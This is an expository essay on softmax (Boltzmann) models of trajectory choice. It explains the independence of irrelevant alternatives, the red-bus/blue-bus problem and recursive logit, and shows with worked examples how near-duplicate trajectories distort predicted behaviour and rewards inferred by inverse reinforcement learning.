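# Similar trajectories and the independence of irrelevant alternatives in softmax models of behaviour

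## What does a softmax over trajectories assume?

The trajectory softmax is a model of how people choose among whole courses of action, such as routes from one place to another. It gives each possible course a probability that rises exponentially with how good it is, so good routes are likely, mediocre ones less likely, and terrible ones very unlikely but never impossible. Robotics researchers usually call it the Boltzmann model, or Boltzmann rationality, because the formula has the same form as one in statistical physics. Economists who study transport call it a logit model of path choice. Both groups use it to predict what people will do and to infer what people want from what they have done.

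The softmax model has a well-known difficulty with similar options. Two walks that differ by a few footsteps count as two separate options, just as two walks through different parts of town do. Whether that is a mistake depends on the formula's assumptions, which are much older than their application to trajectories.

### The formula

Someone walking home from a railway station chooses a street at each corner. Each corner is a *state*, each choice of street is an *action*, and the whole sequence from the platform to her front door is a *trajectory*. A modeller describes the trajectory by *features*, which are quantities the walker might care about, here minutes of walking and busy roads crossed. A *reward* gives each feature a weight, say −1 per minute and −3 per crossing, and the total over the walk is the trajectory's *return*. The route through the park takes ten minutes and crosses no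 busy roads, so its return is −10. The high street takes eight minutes and crosses one busy road, so its return is −11.

The trajectory softmax turns returns into probabilities:

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\xi'}e^{\beta R(\xi')}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $R(\xi)$ is its return, and the sum runs over every trajectory available to the walker. If the park and the high street are the only two trajectories and $\beta$ is 1, she takes the park with probability 0.73.

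The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply she responds to differences in return. When $\beta$ is 0, she picks uniformly at random, and when it is 5, she takes the park 99.3% of the time. Choices alone cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward, since doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), for instance, omits $\beta$ from the formula and includes its effect in the scale of the reward.

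$Z$ is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Where trajectories vary continuously, as the motions of a robot arm do, an integral replaces the sum. The rest of the menu enters the formula only through $Z$, which has one term per trajectory, however similar the trajectories are to each other. When $\beta=0$, every trajectory has the same probability, so a district with a thousand possible walks gets a thousand times the weight of a district with one. Giving every trajectory the same starting weight is itself an assumption. Mathematicians call such a set of starting weights a reference measure.

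The same formula, run backwards, gives a method for reading preferences off behaviour, a task that computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose an observer does not know whether the walker minds crossing busy roads. On one hypothesis her weights are those above. On the other, crossings cost her nothing and only minutes count, which makes the high street better by two points and leaves the park a probability of 0.12. The observer thinks the two hypotheses equally likely and then sees her take the park. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gave to the observed walk and rescales, so the hypothesis that she minds crossings rises from 0.5 to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), about 0.86. With $\theta$ for the unknown reward weights, the general rule is

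$$P(\theta\mid\xi)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,\frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(\xi)}}{Z(\theta)}$$

The observer cannot drop the normaliser, because it changes with $\theta$. A walk is strong evidence for a reward only if that reward makes most of the other walks unattractive, so the list of other walks matters as much for inference as for prediction. In practice the full list is often too long to sum over. Bobu and colleagues use a finite sample of trajectories and a discrete grid for $\theta$, and they warn that the choice of sample can shift the inference considerably.

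### Luce's axiom and the noise behind it

Divide the probability of one trajectory, $a$, by that of another, $b$:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}/Z}{e^{\beta R(b)}/Z}=e^{\beta\,(R(a)-R(b))}$$

The normaliser cancels in the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities, so the ratio doesn't depend on any other trajectory. The odds between the park and the high street are the same however many other routes the town has. This property is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA.

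The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on it in 1959. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey for economists, paraphrases Luce's axiom as the requirement that the relative odds of two alternatives stay put when more alternatives become available. Put formally, let $p_T(i)$ be the probability of choosing $i$ from a menu $T$, and let $S$ be a smaller menu contained in $T$. Then

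$$p_S(i)=\frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{j\in S}p_T(j)}$$

When some options are unavailable, the probabilities of the remaining options are rescaled to sum to one. Luce proved that choice probabilities strictly between zero and one obey this rule exactly when each option $i$ has a positive number $v_i$ such that $p_S(i)=v_i/\sum_{j\in S}v_j$, and that these numbers are unique up to a common factor. Setting $v_i=e^{\beta R(i)}$ gives the softmax, but this exponential form requires further axioms.

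The same formula can be derived by adding noise to utilities. Suppose a person attaches to each option a fixed utility plus a random disturbance and takes the option with the largest total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, whose distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-x})$, the choice probabilities are a softmax of the utilities. (McFadden calls this distribution Weibull, psychologists call it double exponential, and econometricians call it type I extreme value.) *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) contains a short proof, which Yellott credits to Holman and Marley. If the $Y_i$ are independent exponential waiting times with rate 1, then each $-\log Y_i$ is a Gumbel variable. Adding it to the utility $\log v_i$ and picking the largest total is the same as picking the smallest $Y_i/v_i$.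 Each $Y_i/v_i$ is an exponential waiting time with rate $v_i$, so option $i$ has the smallest with probability $v_i/\sum_j v_j$. With two options, other noise distributions produce the same probabilities. Yellott proved that once menus of three options are included, only the Gumbel distribution does, as long as the disturbances are independent and share one distribution.

The disturbances need not be mistakes. As McFadden points out, one person whose tastes fluctuate from trial to trial is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing tastes, each of whom chooses perfectly. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that economists today treat the noise as factors that the person can see and the analyst cannot, while computer scientists tend to build in a direct preference for randomising. Rawat and Rust doubt that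 real people have such a preference.

On either reading, the assumption that the draws are independent is a problem for similar trajectories. Suppose two paths run through the park, one on each side of a flower bed. If the sun is out and the walker fancies the park today, both paths should appeal to her more. The softmax instead gives each path its own draw, as if she could fancy the park on the left side of the flower bed but not on the right. Since she takes the best of all the draws, an option that comes in many versions has more chances to be chosen.

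### Two buses and one car

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, within a year of Luce's book. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony, with a third option added: the same symphony under a different conductor. Transport researchers have long used a commuting version instead. In the version Bierlaire teaches in *Nested logit*, a commuter can go by car or by bus, both take equally long, and utility depends only on travel time. The softmax gives each option a probability of one half.

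If the buses now come in two colours, and red bus and blue bus are listed as separate alternatives, all three utilities are equal and the softmax gives each alternative one third. The car's share falls from a half to a third, although only the colour of some buses has changed. With nine colours of bus, it would fall to a tenth. Almost everyone's intuition is that the car should keep its half and the two buses should get a quarter each. But then adding the blue bus would change the odds between car and red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which IIA forbids.

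Replacing the exponential with another function would not help. McFadden shows this with two bicycles of different colours and a pony. Suppose people split evenly between any two of these options, but when all three are on offer, half choose the pony and a quarter choose each bicycle. In any model that scores each option by its average value alone, if the pony is chosen more often than the first bicycle when all three are available, it must also be chosen more often against the second bicycle than the first bicycle is. But people split evenly in both of those pairings. To predict these choices, a model therefore needs some information about which options resemble each other. McFadden suggested letting tastes vary strongly across people, including the taste for animals over machines, and keeping the independent noise small. Someone who prefers the pony to one bicycle will then almost certainly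 prefer it to the other.

The softmax always obeys IIA, as the two-line calculation above shows, so the common description of this problem as a "failure of IIA" in the softmax is misleading. The axiom fails as a description of how people choose between similar options. The objection also depends on how the modeller defined the options. If the modeller had listed only "car" and "bus", the softmax would have given the intuitive answer, and the axiom doesn't determine whether two colours of bus are one option or two. Merging the two buses into one option is an obvious remedy, but trajectories are harder to group because the modeller doesn't start with a short list of different things to do, and any way of writing down the possible walks through a town will include enormous numbers of close variants.

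According to a tribute in Decision Science News, Luce meant the axiom as a simple theory with testable consequences, not as the correct theory of choice. He seems to have left out item similarity deliberately, so that researchers could learn from the theory's failures what to add.

Voting theory has a different condition with the same name. Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, from 1951, concerns rules that combine many voters' rankings into one collective ranking. It requires the collective order of A and B to depend only on how each voter ranks A against B. The menu stays fixed while the voters' rankings vary, and no probabilities are involved. The Borda count violates this condition. With three candidates, it gives two points for a first place and one for a second. If three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B wins by 7 points to 6. If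 the last two voters move C to the bottom, A wins by 8 to 7, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B. Arrow's condition doesn't apply to a softmax, which describes one chooser and aggregates no rankings.

### Choosing a route corner by corner

The formula assumes that the walker picks a complete route before she leaves the station, although real walkers decide as they go. Whether a model of step-by-step choice counts options differently depends on how the walker values the next corner. In a deterministic environment, where each action leads to one known next state, a particular choice of values reproduces the trajectory softmax exactly.

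Let $V(s)$ be the value of standing at corner $s$. Set it to zero at the destination and work backwards:

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a}e^{\beta\,[r(s,a)+V(s')]}$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking street $a$ from corner $s$, and $s'$ is the corner where that street ends. $V(s)$ is called the *log-sum*, and in the Gumbel reading it is the expected value of the best option, including the noise, up to a constant that cancels. At each corner the walker takes street $a$ with probability $e^{\beta[r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)]}$, which is an ordinary softmax over the streets in front of her. When we multiply these probabilities along a route, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave $e^{\beta[R(\xi)-V(s_0)]}$, where $s_0$ is the start. Since $e^{\beta V(s_0)}$ equals $Z$, this is the trajectory softmax.

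*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2020) uses a network with four routes, of lengths 2, 3, 4 and 6, where the return is minus the length and $\beta$ is 1. A softmax over whole routes gives the shortest route a probability of 0.6572 and the route of length 3, which passes through an intermediate node, a probability of 0.2418. The stepwise calculation gives the same probability for the route of length 3. It puts the value of the intermediate node at −1.6867, so the traveller heads for that node with probability 0.3307 and then takes the direct link with probability 0.7311, and the product is 0.2418.

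The best way onward from that intermediate node has a return of −2, but the node's value is about −1.69 because the second, worse way onward also adds to it. If $N$ equally good continuations leave a node, each with return $r$, the log-sum there is $r+(\log N)/\beta$, so the node gains value merely because many paths lead on from it. This bonus is the stepwise equivalent of counting every trajectory in $Z$.

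*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compares two models on a small network where three equally good paths run from A to B and two of them share their first road. The trajectory softmax gives each path one third, so two thirds of the traffic takes the shared road. A rival stepwise model values each action by its single best continuation, with no bonus for having several. At A it has two equally good actions, so the lone path gets one half and the overlapping paths get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues object that this model gives equally good paths unequal shares, and that the split changes on the trip back from B, where the forks come in a different order. They are right that the position of a fork is a poor reason for a prediction. But one half, a quarter and a quarter are also the intuitive shares for a car and two buses, and a reader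 who regards the overlapping paths as two versions of one route may well prefer them. The rival model produces these shares only because of where the forks are, but that flaw doesn't show that the even split is correct.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of the field by Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), sets out the conditions under which the recursion works. Rewards must add up along the path without discounting, the traveller must be certain to reach the destination, and no loop may be so rewarding that the normaliser becomes infinite. If actions have random outcomes, the cancellation no longer gives the same distribution over trajectories. Ordinary loops are harmless. When Zimmermann and Frejinger add a link that lets travellers circle back, the network has infinitely many paths, but those with at least one loop have only about 3% of the probability.

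Two research communities arrived at this model separately. In machine learning, Ziebart and colleagues derived it in 2008. They wanted a distribution over paths that matched the average features of the observed paths without adding other assumptions. Maximising entropy under that constraint yields the trajectory softmax, and the backward recursion makes it computable on networks with too many paths to list. Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On withheld trips, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the best-continuation model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain over the best-continuation model was larger in log probability, at −6.85 against −7.91 per trip, which makes the typical withheld route nearly three times as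 probable. None of the competing models corrected for overlap between routes, so the test provides little evidence on whether each overlapping route should get a full, separate share of the probability.

In 2013 Mogens Fosgerau, Emma Frejinger and Anders Karlström published the *recursive logit*, a route-choice model derived from econometrics with Gumbel noise on each link. They wanted to avoid hand-picked lists of candidate paths, which can badly distort the estimates. Zimmermann and Frejinger state that the model is equivalent to that of Ziebart and colleagues, and that the transport researchers proposed theirs independently. They find that the two differ in computation, since Ziebart and colleagues approximate the values by iteration, while Fosgerau and colleagues compute them exactly by solving a system of linear equations. They also point out that the recursion removes the need to list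 paths but cannot represent what overlapping paths have in common, because its noise terms are still independent.

These models are now widely used. Bobu and colleagues cite applications to mobile robots, autonomous cars and robot arms, both to predict people's movements and to infer their goals. In transport, Tran and colleagues find the strongest evidence for planning on large networks, reconstructing incomplete trips and generating daily activity schedules, and much less evidence on how travellers respond to changes in the network. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

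## How do near-duplicates change predicted behaviour?

Suppose a person can reach a goal by going left or right around an obstacle, and the two trajectories are equally good. The trajectory softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add two more trajectories on the right that hardly differ from the first, all four have the same return, so each gets 0.25, and the predicted probability of going left falls by half. Bobu and colleagues begin their argument against the model with this example, and they doubt that extra options on the right should make going left so much less likely. With $N$ near-identical trajectories on the right, the left trajectory gets a probability of $1/(N+1)$.

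IIA still holds, since the odds between the left trajectory and any single right-hand one stay at 1:1. But the odds of left versus right go from 1:1 to 1:3, and modellers usually want to predict the side. For example, a robot trying to stay out of someone's way needs to predict which side she will pass on, but not her exact footsteps.

The model also makes odd predictions when an option disappears. If a parked van blocks one of the three right-hand trajectories, the softmax scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion, so the probability of going left rises from a quarter to a third. But someone who wanted the blocked trajectory would presumably take the one next to it, and the probability of going left would stay at a quarter.

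### What a copy is worth

Let the left trajectory have return $R_L$ and let each of the $N$ trajectories on the right have return $R_R$. The probability of going right is

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{N e^{\beta R_R}}{e^{\beta R_L}+N e^{\beta R_R}},\qquad N e^{\beta R_R}=e^{\beta\,\left(R_R+\frac{\log N}{\beta}\right)}$$

So $N$ equally good copies together have the same probability as one trajectory whose return is $(\log N)/\beta$ higher, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. In the example of the walk home from the station, each minute of walking lowered the return by one point. With $\beta=1$, three copies of a route together are as probable as a single route that is 1.1 minutes shorter, and a thousand copies are as probable as one that is 6.9 minutes shorter.

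The same bonus appears with any number of groups of any size. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Entropy*, prove this for a program that repairs computer models of an organism's metabolism by adding and deleting chemical reactions, where many different edits amount to the same repair. Their proof starts from the fact that the softmax maximises expected return plus $1/\beta$ times entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. This entropy has two parts, one for the choice of group and one for the choice of member within the group. For a group of $n$ members, the second part can reach $\log n$, when all members are equally likely. The group therefore receives a bonus of up to $(\log n)/\beta$ for variety that makes no difference to the outcome.

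A higher $\beta$ reduces the effect of the copies, because the bonus shrinks as $\beta$ grows. Suppose left is better than right by one point and there are three copies on the right. At $\beta=1$, left has probability 0.48, compared with 0.73 against a single competitor. At $\beta=5$, it has probability 0.98 even with the three copies. At any finite $\beta$, however, $N$ copies together still outweigh a better trajectory whenever its advantage is smaller than $(\log N)/\beta$.

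Raising $\beta$ does not help when the returns are equal, because they cancel and left's share is $1/(N+1)$ at every $\beta$. If left is better by only 0.01, $\beta$ must exceed 110 before left becomes more likely than three copies combined. But $\beta$ is one number for the whole model, and it is supposed to describe how noisy people's choices are. At 110, the odds that someone takes a route six seconds longer than another would be about one to 60,000. With $\beta=0.1$, by contrast, three copies offset an 11-minute advantage for left. The distortion is therefore largest for people whose choices are noisy, who are the people modellers need a softmax to describe.

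### Counting the ways across a square

Bobu and colleagues argue that real trajectory spaces are also unevenly populated, although they acknowledge that an example with a group of similar trajectories on one side and a single trajectory on the other may seem contrived. Real spaces are continuous and bounded, so they contain a continuum of variants, and some regions hold many more variants than others. A robot arm's movements near the limits of its joints, or through a narrow gap between two obstacles, have few neighbours, and the softmax underrates them for that reason alone.

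A grid makes it possible to count the variants. Suppose the walker must reach the opposite corner of an open square, four steps wide and four steps deep, and each step goes either east or north. Every shortest path has eight steps, of which four go east, so the number of shortest paths is

$$\binom{8}{4}=70$$

Suppose she could also take a covered passage that is eight steps long and allows only one path. All 71 paths are equally good, so under the softmax model she crosses the square with probability 70/71, or 98.6%. If each step reduces the reward by one point and $\beta=1$, the passage would have to be $\log 70 \approx 4.25$ steps shorter for her to be equally likely to take it or cross the square.

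The figure also depends on how finely the modeller draws the grid. If the modeller halves the length of each step, and halves its penalty so that the returns stay the same, the square has 12,870 shortest paths instead of 70, while the passage still has one. The passage's share then drops from one in 71 to one in 12,871, although the square and the walker haven't changed.

The number of paths also affects predictions inside the square. Of the 70 paths on the original grid, 36 pass through the centre and only two follow the edges, so the model predicts that 51% of walkers will pass through the centre and 3% will follow the edges. People who prefer a route with a single turn would follow the edges, and to predict this the modeller would have to add a reward for single-turn routes large enough to outweigh the difference in path counts.

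The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, which can make the total weight of long paths infinite. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the normaliser may fail to converge even if every state has a negative reward. Suppose that each step has a reward of $-0.5$, and that the number of possible walks home doubles with every extra step. There are then $2^T$ walks of length $T$, and at $\beta=1$ each has weight $e^{-0.5T}$. Each longer walk has less weight, but there are so many more of them that the combined weight, about $1.21^T$, grows without limit. A higher $\beta$ does help here, because above about 1.39 the penalty for each step outweighs the doubling. For their taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model within a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths. This saved time and limited the number of loops, but the choice of class also affected every predicted share.

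### Two paths that share a road

Most pairs of routes through a town share some roads but not all. In the three-path network from the previous section, where two of three equally good paths share their first road, the trajectory softmax gives each path a probability of one third. In *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, Knies, Lorca and Melo (2021) consider it "more sensible" to assign one half to the path that shares no road and a quarter to each of the others. In their version, each path has a utility of 1. On the two overlapping paths, the shared road contributes $1-\theta$ and the branch after it contributes $\theta$, for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

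If utility is proportional to length and $\theta$ is 0.01, the two paths share 99% of their length and look like one route with two endings. If $\theta$ is 0.99, they share almost nothing, and a probability of one third for each of the three paths looks about right. So probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter are a good benchmark only when the overlap is large. The plain softmax gives each path a third at every $\theta$, because its formula uses only each path's total utility. This insensitivity to overlap is a clearer fault than any one of its predictions.

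In the stepwise version of the model, the shared road gets extra traffic because having two branches adds $\log 2$ to the value of the fork. With $\beta=1$ and each branch worth $\theta$, the fork's log-sum value is $\theta+\log 2$, or about $\theta+0.69$. At the start, the shared road is therefore worth $(1-\theta)+\theta+\log 2$, or about 1.69, and the lone road is worth 1. The difference of $\log 2$ makes the odds 2:1, so two thirds of travellers take the shared road, and they split equally between its branches.

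Knies and colleagues call travellers in the ordinary recursive logit "choice-loving", since the value of a junction rises with every link that leaves it, however poor the link. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, states that at a single decision the log-sum exceeds the value of the best action by at most $\log(n)/\beta$, where $n$ is the number of actions, and that it reaches this bound when all the actions are equally good. Along a route with many forks, however, the excesses from each decision add up.

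Pitis also defends the bonus as an "option premium", the value of being able to choose rather than having the outcome imposed. This is plausible for a fork between two districts, since a traveller who learns on the way that one has flooded can still go through the other. The two sides of a flower bed offer much less of that flexibility, but the log-sum gives them the same premium.

### Duplicate actions

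Some models avoid the log-sum by valuing each action at the return of its best continuation, written $Q^*(s,a)$, and then choosing among the actions in the current state with

$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Ziebart and colleagues tested this rival model, which gives probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter in the three-path network. But it still counts duplicates separately when they are available in the same state. If the two similar paths leave the start as separate streets, each of the three equally good actions gets a third. The table gives the predicted share of the lone option in several such cases, all with equal returns.

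| Choice | Softmax over trajectories | Softmax over actions, valued by $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left, against three right-hand trajectories that separate at the first step | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Left, against three right-hand trajectories that share their first step | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Passage, against a square with a single gate | 1/71 | 1/2 |
| Passage, against a square entered by a step east or a step north | 1/71 | 1/3 |

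The position of the forks also affects the probabilities of paths inside the square. A walker who follows the action-level model is equally likely to go east or north until she reaches the north or east edge, and after that she has no choice left. Each path along the edges has four such decisions, so its probability is 1/16, compared with 1/70 in the trajectory softmax. Paths with few forks get more probability because the action-level model divides it only among the actions at each point. Ziebart and colleagues call this effect "label bias", a term from machine learning on sequences, and add that the best course of action may then not be the most probable one.

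Pitis gives an example in which all the duplicates are available at once. A language model must choose among 11 equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another and one of which has a different meaning. If each reply counts as a single action, the softmax gives the paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability and the distinct reply 9%. The result is the same whether an action's value comes from its best continuation or from a log-sum, because the replies are already complete.

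Duplicate actions can also harm what an agent learns to do. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward while keeping its choices varied, and in a deterministic environment its ideal behaviour is the trajectory softmax. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this method on a map of four rooms, where the agent started in the bottom right corner and the only reward was at a goal in the top left. The agent's list of actions contained "up", "left" and "down" once each and "right" $n$ times. With $n = 35$, an agent choosing at random from the list would go right 92% of the time.

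As $n$ grew, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm of this kind, stayed near the start and failed to reach the goal. A modified version, which reached the goal, estimates which actions lead to the same next state and in effect counts them as one when it measures variety. In simulated robots, Baram and colleagues found that the same change clearly helped when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent. This fits how the bonus is calculated, since duplicates matter most where returns barely differ.

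Gong and colleagues also compared training methods by testing the program on 2,212 metabolic models it had not seen. With 32 attempts per model, it succeeded on 17.9% when trained without any entropy bonus, 17.1% with a bonus for varied edits, and 20.1% with a method that counted equivalent edits once. The first two figures differ by less than the spread between training runs. The third method included other changes, including a reward for finding new successful repairs, so counting equivalent edits once may explain only part of its advantage.

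Programs that design molecules encounter both kinds of duplicate. They build a molecule one fragment at a time, and the order often doesn't matter. In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) give a small example in which one molecule can be assembled in two orders and two others in only one each. A softmax over trajectories gives the first molecule twice the weight its quality justifies. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) recounts the general rule that an outcome's weight is its reward multiplied by the number of paths to it. The distortion disappears when each outcome has exactly one path.

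Deleu and colleagues can exactly remove the bias toward molecules that can be reached by more paths. They spread a total weight of one over the different ways of reaching each molecule and adjust the return of each trajectory accordingly. Duplicates can still occur among actions. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) describes a graph with three interchangeable nodes, where attaching a new node to any of the three produces the same result. A program that counts these as three different actions gives that step three times the correct weight. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) treats this as a separate bias that remains after correcting for the number of paths.

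Two trajectories that build molecules are equivalent if they produce the same molecule. Routes have no such clear test of equivalence, since the walker's possible routes all end at her front door and merging trajectories with the same endpoint would leave her with only one option.

### Continuous trajectories and the choice of coordinates

Movements through open space vary continuously, so the modeller cannot count copies. The softmax becomes a probability density, and the width of a region affects its total probability as the number of copies did in the discrete case. But width depends on the coordinates the modeller uses to describe a trajectory.

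Suppose the walker's route is 1,200 metres long, and she is indifferent between all speeds from 1 to 2 metres per second. If the modeller describes her walk by its speed, the density is uniform in speed, and she walks slower than 1.5 metres per second with probability 1/2. If the modeller describes the same walks by their duration, with the same returns and $\beta$, the density is uniform from 600 to 1,200 seconds. Walking slower than 1.5 metres per second means taking more than 800 seconds, which has probability 400/600, or 2/3.

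A correct conversion from speed $v$ to duration $t$ multiplies the density by $|dv/dt|$. A modeller who writes a new softmax in terms of duration leaves this factor out, which is equivalent to adding a reward bonus of $(1/\beta)\log|dt/dv|$ to each speed. In this example, a walk at 1 metre per second gets four times the weight of a walk at 2 metres per second. The same thing happens when one modeller describes a robot arm by the angles of its joints and another by the position of its hand.

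A wide range of poor actions can outweigh a narrow range of good ones, even when the coordinates are fixed. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) construct a task in which an agent picks two numbers between −1 and 1 in turn. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second number within 0.1 of zero earns one point, and any other loses 20. In the bad state, every number loses one point. An agent that can choose numbers precisely should therefore go to the good state.

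At $\beta=1$, a softmax agent is more likely to go to the bad state. The best outcome there is two points worse, but the range of numbers that achieves it is ten times as wide, and this adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, which outweighs the two points. With a slight discount on later rewards, Zhang and colleagues calculate a log-sum value of −0.304 for the bad state and −0.603 for the good one, so the ideal softmax agent goes to the bad state 57% of the time. When they ran soft actor-critic on the task, its choices settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. PPO, a common algorithm that does not add entropy to its values, learned to go to the good state.

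At $\beta=2$ the advantage of width would fall to 1.15 points and the softmax would favour the good state. Changing $\beta$ is not a general remedy, because Zhang and colleagues prove that for any $\beta$ the mistake recurs at some reward for the bad state that is still below the best reward in the good state. They found a similar pattern in a simulated four-rotor drone. Soft actor-critic learned to follow a path under simplified physics but failed under realistic physics, where only a narrow range of actions keeps the drone stable, while PPO succeeded. These results are about trained controllers, not people, but a softmax model of a person threading a needle would be similarly biased towards the many ways of missing.

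A modeller can make the dependence on width explicit by writing the reference measure, $\mu$, into the probability of a set of trajectories $A$:

$$P(A)=\frac{\int_A e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,d\mu(\xi)}{\int e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,d\mu(\xi)}$$

Pitis points out that with continuous actions the modeller must also choose the measure $\mu$, and that IIA does not settle this choice because it restricts only the ratios of densities for a given $\mu$. Soft actor-critic takes $\mu$ to be ordinary length, area or volume in whatever coordinates the engineer chose for the actions.

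Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly use a reference policy $\pi_0$ in the same role, so that the probability of a reply $a$ is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the reply's value. In the example of the 11 replies, a reference weight of 1/2 for the distinct reply and 1/20 for each paraphrase would restore the 50:50 split. To set those weights, someone must first decide that the ten paraphrases are versions of one reply.

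## How do near-duplicates distort inferred goals and rewards?

To infer what a person wants from what she does, an observer must compute the normaliser for each reward she might have. Extra copies of a trajectory add more to the normaliser under a reward that makes them attractive than under one that doesn't. The inference therefore depends on how many copies the observer lists, even when the person's behaviour stays the same.

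### Learning too little and too much

Suppose a walker can go left or right around an obstacle and chooses by softmax with $\beta=1$. An observer knows that one side is worth one point more to her than the other, and initially considers each side equally likely to be the better one. If there is one trajectory on each side, she takes the better side with probability 0.73. Seeing her go left therefore raises the observer's probability that she prefers left from 0.5 to 0.73, and seeing her go right would raise the probability that she prefers right by the same amount.

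Now suppose the observer lists three near-identical trajectories on the right. The left trajectory has probability $e/(e+3)=0.475$ if she prefers left and $1/(1+3e)=0.109$ if she prefers right. If the observer sees it, the probability that she prefers left rises to 0.81. Each right-hand trajectory has probability 0.297 if she prefers right and 0.175 if she prefers left, so if the observer sees one of them, the probability that she prefers right rises to only 0.63.

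Bobu and colleagues call these errors *under-learning* and *over-learning*. The observer under-learns from a demonstration with many good neighbours, because the neighbours are good for the same reason and take up much of the probability. The observer over-learns from an isolated demonstration.

The effect comes entirely from the ratio of the two normalisers. If the worse side has a return of zero and there are $N$ trajectories on the right, the normaliser is $Z_L=e+N$ when she prefers left and $Z_R=1+Ne$ when she prefers right. Each observation multiplies the odds of the hypothesis it supports by

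$$\text{left: } e\cdot\frac{Z_R}{Z_L},\qquad \text{right: } e\cdot\frac{Z_L}{Z_R}$$

The product of these two factors is always $e^2$, so one side loses as much evidence as the other gains. As $N$ grows, the factor for a right-hand trajectory falls towards 1, and the observer learns almost nothing from seeing one.

| Trajectories on the right | Belief that she prefers left, after seeing left | Belief that she prefers right, after seeing one right-hand trajectory |
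|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Very many | 0.88 | 0.50 |

These posteriors are correct if she chooses among all the listed trajectories by softmax. If she first picks a side and then takes whichever footsteps come naturally, both beliefs should stay at 0.73 in every row.

More observations do not correct the error. Suppose the observer lists three trajectories on the right and watches her go right eight times and left three times. An observer who modelled the choice of side would be 99% sure that she prefers right. The trajectory softmax gives a 54% probability that she prefers *left*. Under that model, she would go right 52% of the time if she preferred left and 89% of the time if she preferred right, and her actual rate of 73% lies between the two.

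When the observer estimates the difference in return instead of choosing between two fixed hypotheses, the bias is $(\log N)/\beta$. This is the bonus that copies gave the right-hand side in prediction, and the observer now subtracts it from that side's estimated return to explain why she doesn't go right more often. If she is indifferent and goes each way half the time, an observer who lists three right-hand trajectories concludes that left is better by $\log 3$, or 1.1 points.

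A modeller who tests the estimated reward only on the list of options used to fit it will not find this mistake. The fitted model correctly predicts a 50:50 split at that obstacle, because the penalty in the estimated reward cancels the extra probability from the copies. But at another obstacle with one trajectory on each side, the same reward predicts that she will go left 75% of the time.

When demonstrations support different rewards, the isolated ones also dominate the inference. In one simulation by Bobu and colleagues, the trajectory softmax gave little weight to demonstrations in crowded regions and assigned high probability to a single reward. That reward was the true one, but they note that it could as easily have been wrong.

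### Was the behaviour aimed at anything?

An observer may also ask whether a person was pursuing a goal at all. One test compares a softmax that includes the goal with uniform noise, under which every trajectory is equally likely. If there is one trajectory on each side, a person who prefers right takes the right-hand one with probability 0.73, and noise produces it with probability 0.5. Seeing the right-hand trajectory therefore favours the goal by a factor of 1.46.

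With three trajectories on the right, each has probability 0.297 under a preference for right and 0.25 under noise, so its factor falls from 1.46 to 1.19. The left trajectory has probability 0.475 under a preference for left and 0.25 under noise, so its factor rises from 1.46 to 1.90. Raising $\beta$ widens this gap. For a person who always takes the better side, the factor is 4 for the left trajectory and 4/3 for each right-hand one, compared with 2 for either side without copies.

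This is partly reasonable. If aimless people spread evenly over four separate lanes, three quarters of them go right by accident, so going right is weak evidence of purpose. But if the three trajectories on the right are variants of one route, an aimless person would presumably go left half the time, and the factor should be 1.46 on both sides.

The observer must therefore use the same reference measure for the goal and for the noise. Suppose the noise model gives the two sides equal probability while the goal model remains a softmax over four trajectories. The left trajectory then has probability 0.475 under a preference for left and 0.5 under noise, so seeing her go left would count slightly against her preferring left.

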